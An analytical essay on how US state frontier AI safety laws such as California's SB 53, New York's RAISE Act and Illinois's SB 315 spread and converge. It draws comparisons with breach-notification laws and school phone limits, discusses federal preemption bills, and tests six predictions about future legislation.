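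The third difference is feedback. Parents in New York could see their children talking to an AI program, and they complained until the city changed its policy. The disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent are rare, so years can pass without any sign of whether a law works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a law and 0.5% with one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 95.1% without the law and 97.5% with it, so five such years would be almost no evidence of whether the law works. Comparing states doesn't help, because they all use the same models. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Nevada get the safer model too.

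Leicht points out that such laws impose costs immediately and deliver benefits later, if at all, which makes them easy to attack. He also expects milder harms to raise awareness before any catastrophe. Incident reports could supply some of the missing feedback. Until then, legislators with little evidence will probably rely more on one another's wording, so the laws that pass will differ less. Big changes will also probably follow dramatic events more than gradual learning.

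The fourth difference is that a school rule mostly helps or harms students where it is adopted, while a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not stop at a state line. Suppose a law costs the state that passes it $5 million a year and prevents $100 million a year in expected harm, spread across the country by population. California has nearly 12% of Americans, so it would save its residents nearly $12 million and gain by acting alone. A state with 1% of the population would save its residents $1 million and lose $4 million overall, although the country would gain $95 million. Small states therefore have good reason to leave such laws to others, which should increase the number of gaps. This also strengthens the case for a federal law, which could end the state patchwork.

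The fifth difference, that a few developers sell the same models everywhere, should lower fragmentation more than anything else on this list.

### The California effect and its limits

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way a large market's strict rule can become everyone's practice. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains how this happens. A company must meet California's standard to sell there, and making one product is often cheaper than making two, so the company applies the strict standard to everything it sells. It may then lobby other governments to adopt the same rule, so that competitors who don't sell in California have to bear the cost too.

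A carmaker, for example, might face a rule that adds $50 to the cost of each car. If it sells 900,000 cars a year in states without the rule, meeting the standard everywhere costs an extra $45 million. If a second production line would cost $60 million, the carmaker will build all its cars to the standard. If the second line would cost $30 million, it will build two kinds of car, and only those sold in California will meet the standard.

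A developer writes a published safety framework only once, so covering other states with it costs almost nothing extra. The same is true of testing a model before release, since a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state.

Bradford lists the conditions for the effect, all of which must hold. The market must be large, and the government must have the staff and the will to enforce strict rules. The rules must target something that cannot move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers rather than capital. And it must be impractical or too costly for the company to keep different standards in different places. If a small state demanded something expensive, a developer might stop selling there. If a state required its own approval before release, the developer could block users in that state and launch everywhere else. A company could also easily confine a rule on what a chatbot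 may tell a 14-year-old to one state, by changing the product for accounts there.

The effect changes what companies do more reliably than it changes laws. Bradford finds that companies often follow the strict rule everywhere, even though other governments never change their own rules. State laws could therefore differ widely while each developer followed the same practices in all fifty states.

The evidence for the California effect is uneven. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a study of car emission standards, found support for it in developing countries' exports of cars and parts to countries with stricter standards. A study of labor rights by Greenhill and co-authors found that whom a country trades with matters, but how much it trades does not. The ten essays that *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* introduces report, on balance, that standards have become stricter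 but still differ between countries.

California is unusually well placed to set AI rules because it is a large market and, as Carnegie stresses, home to many of the most important developers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares SB 53 with the state's car emission and privacy rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with Europe's data protection law. Both are expectations, and neither source measures what developers do in states without a law.

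### Breach notices and school phones

Two other state policies help show which parts of the school pattern are specific to schools. Data-breach notification laws, which require organizations to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal data, resemble frontier AI laws because they bind companies that operate nationwide and mostly require disclosure. State limits on phones in schools resemble chatbot rules, but legislatures passed most of them, so they show how legislators respond to new technology in classrooms.

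| Policy | First state | Spread | Main remaining differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | California, 2002 | 43 states by 2008, all 50 by 2018 | Data covered, harm required, deadlines, notice to officials |
| School phone limits | Florida, 2023 | 31 states by fall 2025, at least 40 by October 2026 | Grades and hours covered, who writes the policy |
| Chatbot guidance | Oregon, 2023 | 35 states by August 2026 | Legal force, district practice |

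California enacted the first breach law in 2002, and no other state followed for more than two years. In 2005 a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint affected 163,000 consumers, and 22 states passed laws that year, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures in Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Significant Federal and State Legislative Activity* (2005), a law firm update from that July, reports that most of the new laws followed California's text and that many people credited California's law with forcing ChoicePoint to disclose the breach. California's law therefore helped produce the news that persuaded other states to pass their own.

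Legislators did not wait to find out whether the laws worked. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, noted that many states had adopted them before anyone had fully measured their effects. In 2023, five years after the last state acted, Kesari was still asking the question in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*

All fifty states now have a breach notice law. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, calls these laws "a nationwide rule — but with variations." About 30 of them excuse a company from sending notices if harm is unlikely, but their definitions of harm vary. Arizona's test is "substantial economic loss". California requires notice whether or not harm is likely. Thirty-four laws also require notice to the state attorney general, often only above a certain number of victims, such as 250 in Oregon and 500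 in California. Hayes found deadlines of 30 to 90 days in 16 laws, while most of the others use wording like "without unreasonable delay".

Late laws were stricter. Hamilton (2025) checked for three demanding provisions: a fixed deadline, coverage of biometric data and coverage of health data. As first enacted, the 43 laws passed by 2008 contained six such provisions in total, and the seven passed later contained nine. Early states then partly caught up. Of all the states, 35 have amended the content of their laws, and 12 of the 17 with a fixed deadline added it later. Seven late laws are too few to give a precise trend, but the pattern suggests that states usually amend their first law.

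Breach laws also show the limits of the California effect. A company that applied California's rule everywhere would notify all its customers after any covered breach, however harmless. Dempsey suspects that some companies do notify when in doubt, while others notify only where a law clearly requires it. Companies can treat states differently because each notice goes to a named person in a particular state. For the same reason, other states needed their own laws to ensure that their residents heard about every breach. A published safety framework reaches everyone, so other states have much less reason to copy the law that requires it. Frontier AI laws are therefore less likely to spread to all fifty states than breach laws were.

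Phone limits spread even faster. Florida passed the first in 2023, and two years later half the states had one, according to CBS News' *Half of states now have laws that ban or regulate cellphones*. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 31 states and the District of Columbia by the start of the 2025-26 school year. *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (2024), a tracker kept by Prothero, Langreo and Klein, listed at least 40 in October 2026. Both parties sponsored the laws, and states soon began tightening them. Georgia, for example, extended its limits from the lower grades to high school in 2026, according to the Education Commission of the States.

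The phone laws leave many decisions to districts. In July 2025, Education Week counted only four states with a single statewide policy and 27 that told districts to write their own within set limits, which is close to how Ohio and Tennessee handle chatbots. Legislators could act on phones easily because every parent and teacher could see them and a state that restricted them kept the benefit for its own students, neither of which is true of frontier AI.

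### How far anyone can forecast the spread

Both policies are poor evidence of how often state policies spread, because they are well known for having spread. Connor and Clauset warn that studies of successful policies may have made certain causes look general when the same causes were present in just as many failures.

Connor and Clauset had more success forecasting when a policy would become national, using a simple S-shaped curve of adoptions. They fitted the curve to the dates of the first few adoptions, picked a plausible number of states at which the federal government might act, and found the year the curve reached that number. Fitted to the first ten states to allow same-sex marriage, the curve gave 2015 as the most likely year for a national rule, which was correct, but only 44% of the probability fell within two years of that date.

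The curve did worse with laws restricting the ingredients of methamphetamine. With data from the first five states, it put 39% of the probability within two years of the correct year. With data from the first ten, it put only 26% there, because fifteen more states then acted almost at once in late 2005. The forecast would have gone wrong in the same way for the breach laws, which had one adopter at the end of 2004 and so no curve to fit.

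Connor and Clauset also tested the method only on policies that did become national, so it can suggest when a national law will come if one is coming, but not whether one is. Their forecast for legal recreational marijuana had a median year of 2023, and that year passed without a national law. This doesn't refute the forecast, which put half the probability on later years, but forecasts this spread out rule out little.

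They advise future researchers to assume, until someone shows otherwise, that each policy spreads for its own reasons and that its general features predict nothing. On that assumption, school responses to chatbots can't predict frontier AI rules. The assumption is too strong here, because they tested whether and when policies became national and did not examine what the laws said. Legislators may be more consistent in how they borrow text or respond to scandals. Still, the advice is a good reason to prefer predictions that can be proved wrong.

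### Six predictions and what would refute them

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed frontier AI laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that the three laws share scope, definitions and core duties, so anyone predicting the text of such laws now already knows part of the answer. The predictions are real forecasts only for states that have not yet acted and events that have not yet happened.

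1. Large states that act early will set the text that others use. Schools give little support for this, since California published its guidance second and few states cited it. The support comes from breach laws and from California's position as both market and home of the developers. Carnegie thought SB 53 could become a blueprint for other states and perhaps for Congress. The prediction fails if most later laws take their definitions and duties from a small state or an outside group's template, or if they have no common source. Comparing sentences would settle it, as it did for Wyoming's school guidance.

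2. Later states will copy wording without waiting for results. They did so with school guidance and with breach laws, and evidence on rare disasters will be even scarcer. It would count against this if sponsors cited measured effects of an earlier law, such as what its incident reports revealed, and changed their bills to match. So would a fall in adoptions after a study found that an earlier law had achieved nothing.

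3. Most states will pass no frontier AI law. Many states wrote school guidance, but far fewer imposed mandates, and a state can benefit from California's disclosure rules for free. A reasonable test is whether 25 states have such laws by the end of 2028, a little over three years after California's. Phone limits reached half the states in two years and breach laws in about four, so 25 by then would mean that frontier AI laws were spreading at a similar pace. If Congress displaced state law before 2028, the prediction would go untested.

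4. The laws that pass will differ mainly in strictness and legal force. They will cover much the same companies and dangers, but with different deadlines, fines and checks. Breach laws are a warning here, because they also differ in what data they cover. Bills can diverge in this way too. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that ignores training compute and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. If several states enacted definitions like that and drew in many companies that California leaves out, the prediction would be wrong.

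5. Party will explain little of what the laws contain. Memon and colleagues found no clear partisan pattern in school guidance, though their sample was small, and phone limits had support from both parties. Frontier AI may be different, since Leicht describes safety rules becoming politicized in both Europe and the United States. Party could also decide which states legislate without affecting what their laws say. The prediction fails if Republican and Democratic legislatures pass laws with systematically different duties. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors, so a test needs some Republican states to pass laws as well.

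6. Shocks will cause abrupt swings. ChoicePoint turned one state's law into 23 states' laws within a year. To avoid finding a shock after every swing, one has to define it in advance, for instance as an incident that kills people or costs more than $1 billion and that investigators trace to a frontier model. The prediction fails if such an incident happens and no more states pass laws in the following year than in the year before. It also fails if the largest jumps come in quiet years. New York City's schools are a reason for doubt, because the city reversed itself twice without any single disaster, the second time after months of organized pressure. But California's reporting rules could bring to light an incident that a company would otherwise have kept quiet, as its breach law did with ChoicePoint.

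## How frontier AI rules have spread so far

California's SB 1047, the first frontier AI bill to pass a state legislature, never became law. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, as well as modified versions that took a tenth of both amounts. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out computing clusters to know which customers were training models on them. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

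Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned a study of the options, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *The California Report* endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they handle dangers and outsiders can check those disclosures.

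### From California to Illinois

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It had no shutdown requirement and put duties only on developers. In July, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before passage. They also dropped a clause that would have let the attorney general propose ways to cover dangerous smaller developers. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 for considering only the largest models, and that clause addressed his objection better than anything in the final law. The law's main duties still depend on size, since they fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

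New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had acted, and that version was much closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury, required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and set higher fines. It also covered "distilled" models, which are cheap models trained on a stronger model's output, probably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released one.

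None of those provisions survived Governor Kathy Hochul's negotiations with the sponsors. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) shows that the law she signed in December 2025 copies California's in many places. Most of the legislative findings, which explain what a legislature believes and intends, are the same, as are the definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and foundation model. New York added an office that receives company reports and can create new transparency requirements by regulation. It left out California's whistleblower protections, perhaps because existing state law already provides some similar protections.

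Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, keeps California's requirements for published frameworks and incident reports but restores the audits that the other two states had dropped. From 2028, the largest developers must hire independent auditors every year to examine their safety plans, according to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), an analysis by a California lawyer.

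| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days or 72 hours (accounts differ) |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
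| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million at first, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | Optional, but developers must say whether they used one | Same as California | Every year from 2028 |

The New York fine comes from a November 2026 article in The Paypers, a payments news site. CSIS gives Illinois's ordinary deadline as 15 days, while Tokmakov gives it as 72 hours. Neither is reliable enough on details to settle which is right. Tokmakov sets the property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident at $1 million, almost certainly a slip for the $1 billion that CSIS found in every current state bill, and CSIS dates the start of SB 53 a year too late.

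A tally of statutes would count New York's policy twice. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists two New York acts on AI developers, the RAISE Act and a later act on developers' transparency and safety duties.

State legislators took the 10^26 threshold for training compute from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had identified only three models above that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain, and Brookings expected SB 53 to reach five to eight companies. But if Epoch was roughly right, three states copied a threshold that missed most of the leading models.

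### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared the three laws with SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU AI Act's code of practice, the voluntary commitments that 20 AI companies made around a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal to legislators from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All nine share four duties. A developer must write a safety framework, assess the risks of its models, take measures to reduce them, and publish the framework, usually with the option to remove sensitive details.

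The frameworks agree less on everything else. Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft, appear in every framework except Anthropic's. Only SB 1047 had a shutdown requirement. It would also have made audits compulsory, as the Illinois law and the Michigan bill do, while the other state texts leave them optional. California and New York regulate only developers, while Illinois and Michigan also put duties on auditors, who can face penalties. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers from doing audits.

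CSIS finds that the nine frameworks agree on how to govern a model but differ on which models, harms and actors to cover. That is true of the group as a whole, but the nine include a vetoed bill, two pending bills and several nonbinding texts. Most of the disagreement over models and harms comes from SB 1047, Michigan and the EU. The three state laws in force or soon to take effect cover nearly the same companies and dangers.

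The EU's rules reach much further than the state laws.

| | The three state laws | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with large revenues | Heaviest duties above 10^25, or for smaller models that the EU's AI Office designates; lighter duties from 10^23 |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes with little human control, loss of control over AI | The same, plus large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
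| Scale of harm | More than 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage | From a single death, serious injury or rights violation |
| Incident deadlines | 24 hours to 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm |

The code also requires outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified experts. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it spells out are binding under the Act. A company that fully complied with the EU's rules would therefore have done most of what California requires, though it would still have to send its reports to California officials.

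CSIS doubts that this similarity means American states copied Brussels. The Biden order came out while EU negotiators were still settling their own threshold, and the same people then worked on several texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and later chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and helped lead another of those groups. The same few companies lobbied everywhere. This overlap is close to the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell traced to the professions.

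This agreement is poor evidence that the shared rules work. The four common duties are largely what the big developers had already agreed to do, and outside graders think the developers do it badly. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism, and a risk management rating in which the best company scored 34%.

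### Pending bills and states with none

Michigan's HB 4668 departs furthest from California's text because it covers developers based on their spending instead of training compute. CSIS thinks the sponsors set the threshold for a single model at $5 million to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. The bill requires outside audits but lets developers decide whether and how to report incidents. It was far from passage in mid-2026, and CSIS thinks it may lose its unusual clauses as it advances, as the RAISE Act did.

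Massachusetts has two proposals. One, S. 2630, closely follows SB 53, including its revenue threshold. The other, a Senate clause in an economic development bill, would make large developers hire independent evaluators to test their models for catastrophic risk every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026) notes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that this would be the strictest state rule in the country. Illinois's auditors will examine a company's safety plan once a year, while the Massachusetts evaluators would examine the models themselves. Google and OpenAI opposed the clause, and in August OpenAI urged Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. In early September a conference committee still had to decide whether to keep the clause, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs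 a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

Utah, where Republicans control the legislature, considered a transparency bill that overlapped with SB 53. Steptoe's list of laws enacted by August 3, 2026 doesn't include it. The list is incomplete, since it omits a Connecticut law that CSIS mentions, but Utah's legislature had finished its session months earlier.

The other forty-seven states have no comparable law. Virginia and Connecticut come closest, with laws on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check AI systems under state oversight. Most other states could not have acted later in 2026, since Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted only seven legislatures still in session. Many states have worked on other AI questions, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states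 were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings.

### Why the texts match

Companies subject to the rules encouraged states to copy each other. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026) describes how OpenAI turned to the states after the industry failed to get the federal law it wanted. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the plan "reverse federalism", in which the company lobbies a few large states to pass laws that "mirror each other" until they amount to a national standard that Congress never passed. He took the idea from data privacy, where tech lobbyists had obtained nearly identical laws in many states.

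Governors did much to align the state laws. Lehane told Politico that they were "incredibly important", and that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that their states would lose some of the AI economy if they passed a strict law. If he is right, competition between states, one of the four mechanisms of policy diffusion, helped weaken the bills, while copying made them alike. Lehane has an interest in presenting both laws as his successes, and Newsom's spokesperson said it was false that any one party had engineered the governor's decisions. But Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that fought OpenAI over these bills, also says the company got Hochul to align her law with California's. Hochul gave no public reason for doing so, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think she saw SB 53's approach as less likely to provoke the industry.

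Anthropic has pushed the other way, according to Tokmakov's summary of a July 2026 Politico article on the two companies' strategies. The company endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and then supported stricter bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, on the theory that each state can raise the standard for the next. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local policy, told Politico that Anthropic no longer believed transparency and self-reporting were sufficient. The two strategies sometimes lead to the same bill, as when both companies backed Illinois's audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to press Illinois to copy California's law, without audits, and was pleasantly surprised.

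OpenAI's position is also less simple than "reverse federalism" suggests. Stan (2026) points out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's president helps fund super PACs (political groups that can spend without limit) that want a federal framework to override state rules. One network he supports spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, according to Politico. Groups backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. Spending like this could deter legislators elsewhere from sponsoring frontier AI bills, which would leave more gaps, though nobody has shown that it has had this effect.

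Fear of a patchwork gave legislators their own reason to copy other states' rules. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's lobbyist Lehane (2026) warns that extra provisions lead to "policy creep" and rules that regulators struggle to enforce. A state that matched California could also hope to avoid a fight with the federal government. A leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was still a main target.

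Unlike TeachAI's template, California's text spread partly because the companies that had to obey it preferred it to the alternatives. New York could learn almost nothing from the results of California's law, because Hochul signed the RAISE Act before SB 53 took effect.

### Chatbots for children

States differ more over companion chatbots and children, where no single text has become the model. California's SB 243 lets people sue operators of companion chatbots for $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, and from July 2027 operators must report to the state's suicide prevention office. Legislators have proposed adding age checks, yearly assessments of risks to children and independent audits, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker June 2026* (2026). Illinois and Nevada regulate AI used for therapy. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's general AI law, and companies first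 get 60 days to fix a violation.

These laws differ in subject as well as strictness, so a company can't satisfy them all by following the strictest. Tokmakov concludes that state laws now differ more in enforcement than in substance. His examples don't quite support that, because the Texas and California laws cover different conduct. No study has compared children's chatbot laws as carefully as CSIS compared the frontier AI laws. But enforcement does differ greatly between the two states. In California, families can sue a chatbot operator, whereas in Texas only one official can take action, and the operator has two months to respond.

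Child-protection rules can vary more easily between states because an operator can change a chatbot for accounts in one state, and a state that protects its own children keeps the benefit. The rules may also vary with politics, since Lehane expects AI safety laws in Republican states to put more emphasis on children. He wants states to keep experimenting with youth protection but warns them against experimenting with frontier safety.

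### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill, contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but Congress dropped the moratorium before passing the bill. A second attempt to bar states from regulating AI also failed that year.

The December 2025 executive order tried to get a similar result without Congress. It threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of grants, and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the FCC can do this, since it has never regulated AI developers in this way and probably lacks the authority. The FCC could still publish a voluntary standard. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let their states accept a federal standard as equivalent to their own, and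 if both states did so, developers could follow one set of rules.

The administration's view of frontier AI changed in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered having the government review such models before release, but its June order made the review voluntary.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as one of a growing number of proposals. Like the state laws, it would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks. In exchange, for three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according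 to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The block would mostly not apply to laws about how products treat children.

Safety advocates liked the draft's duties but not its preemption of state rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of that preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told a news service carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Anthropic took a similar position that month, asking Congress not to block state rules without a rigorous federal law, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

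Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors introduced its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors' summary still promised to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for a federal floor that states could exceed. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cited whistleblower accounts and incidents involving AI agents over the summer.

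By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
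- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow.

In eighteen months, the leading proposals went from a ten-year block on state AI laws, to a three-year block on laws about model development, to no block on stricter laws. Preemption could return. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. If one of the three bills passed, the federal rules would apply in every state, including the 47 that have no law of their own. States could still differ in how far they went beyond that minimum.

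### Experiment or needless cost

CSIS calls the states laboratories of democracy, and their bills have helped show which AI rules can pass. A shutdown requirement failed in California, disclosure passed in three states, and compulsory audits failed twice in California and once in New York before passing in Illinois. From 2028, the Illinois audits should also show how much auditing costs and whether enough qualified auditors exist. State laws can also change what Congress will accept. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that every stricter state law gives safety advocates more leverage in federal negotiations, and the proposals since June fit that argument. An article in Lawfare adds that companies would have little reason to put safety first if Congress barred the states from acting.

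Comparing states can't show whether these laws prevent disasters, and the laws are also badly designed for learning from experience. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies how officials should analyze the incident reports they receive.

Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, object that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are using state AI rules to impose their will on the rest of the country. For frontier AI this is partly true, since an audit that Illinois requires covers a model that Texans also use. But Texans benefit from the audit too, because a catastrophe caused by the model could harm them whatever their own legislature decides.

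The other argument, which Lehane makes, is that a patchwork takes resources away from safety, especially at start-ups and small companies. This is a weak argument against the three existing laws because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that developers did not yet face the heavy extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Illinois's audits had still not begun by the end of that year.

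Costs could rise if more states follow Massachusetts. Illinois requires one audit a year, and the Massachusetts proposal would add three evaluations, bringing the total to four. If ten more states each required three evaluations under their own rules, a developer would face 34 a year, most of them repeating the same tests. If those states accepted the Massachusetts evaluations instead, the total would remain four. The cost of differing state rules therefore depends heavily on whether states accept each other's evaluations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already have a clause that gives this kind of recognition to federal standards, and legislators could write one for other states.

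Lehane is more convincing when he says that states lack the classified information and technical staff to test models for national security dangers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) gives another reason for restraint, that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so it recommends starting with compulsory transparency. Uncertainty about how the technology will change is also a reason not to make every state's rules identical. If the 10^26 threshold misses most leading models, a state with a different test, even one as awkward as Michigan's, would help reveal the problem.

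### Scoring the predictions

Three laws are very little evidence, and a prediction that fits laws already on the books has passed an easy test.

1. Large states that act early will set the text that others use. This has held so far. New York copied California's wording, Illinois built on it, and the Massachusetts S. 2630 bill follows it. New York's legislature passed its bill before California enacted SB 53, but the governor and the sponsors then rewrote it to match California's law. The compute threshold is an exception, because it came from a federal order. Michigan and the Massachusetts evaluation clause are the next real tests.

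2. Later states will copy wording without waiting for results. This has held too, most clearly in New York, which acted before California had any results to offer. Illinois legislators passed their bill in May 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, and neither CSIS nor Tokmakov mentions evidence from California's first reports. Illinois did change the model by adding audits, but it seems to have done so on a judgment that disclosure was insufficient.

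3. Most states will pass no frontier AI law. This is undecided, because the test is whether 25 states have one by the end of 2028. Twenty-two more would have to act in two years. That looks unlikely, but breach notification laws also started slowly and then jumped in a single year. The retreat from preemption makes it more likely that the test will run its course.

4. The laws that pass will differ mainly in strictness and legal force. This has held for the three laws, which cover the same developers and dangers but have different deadlines and fines. Illinois strains it a little by regulating auditors as well as developers, which changes whom the law covers. If Michigan's bill passed with its spending thresholds intact, and other states copied them, the prediction would fail.

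5. Party will explain little of what the laws contain. This is undecided, since Democratic governors signed all three. Even that pattern could be chance. If half the governors are Democrats and party makes no difference, three out of three would be Democrats one time in eight. The Utah bill's overlap with SB 53 suggests that Republican legislators may start from the same text, but a bill that hasn't passed says little about what a majority would accept. Lehane's expectation that Republican states will concentrate on children is a reason to doubt the prediction.

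6. Shocks will cause abrupt swings. This is undecided. The test requires an incident that kills people or costs more than $1 billion. The Mythos release was an announcement, and it changed the federal debate without any such disaster, which suggests that the test may be too narrow. The states show no swing so far. Two governors signed frontier AI laws in 2025 and one in 2026, the year of Mythos and the summer's incidents. But most legislatures had gone home by that summer, so the sessions that begin in January 2027 will be the first in which many states could respond.
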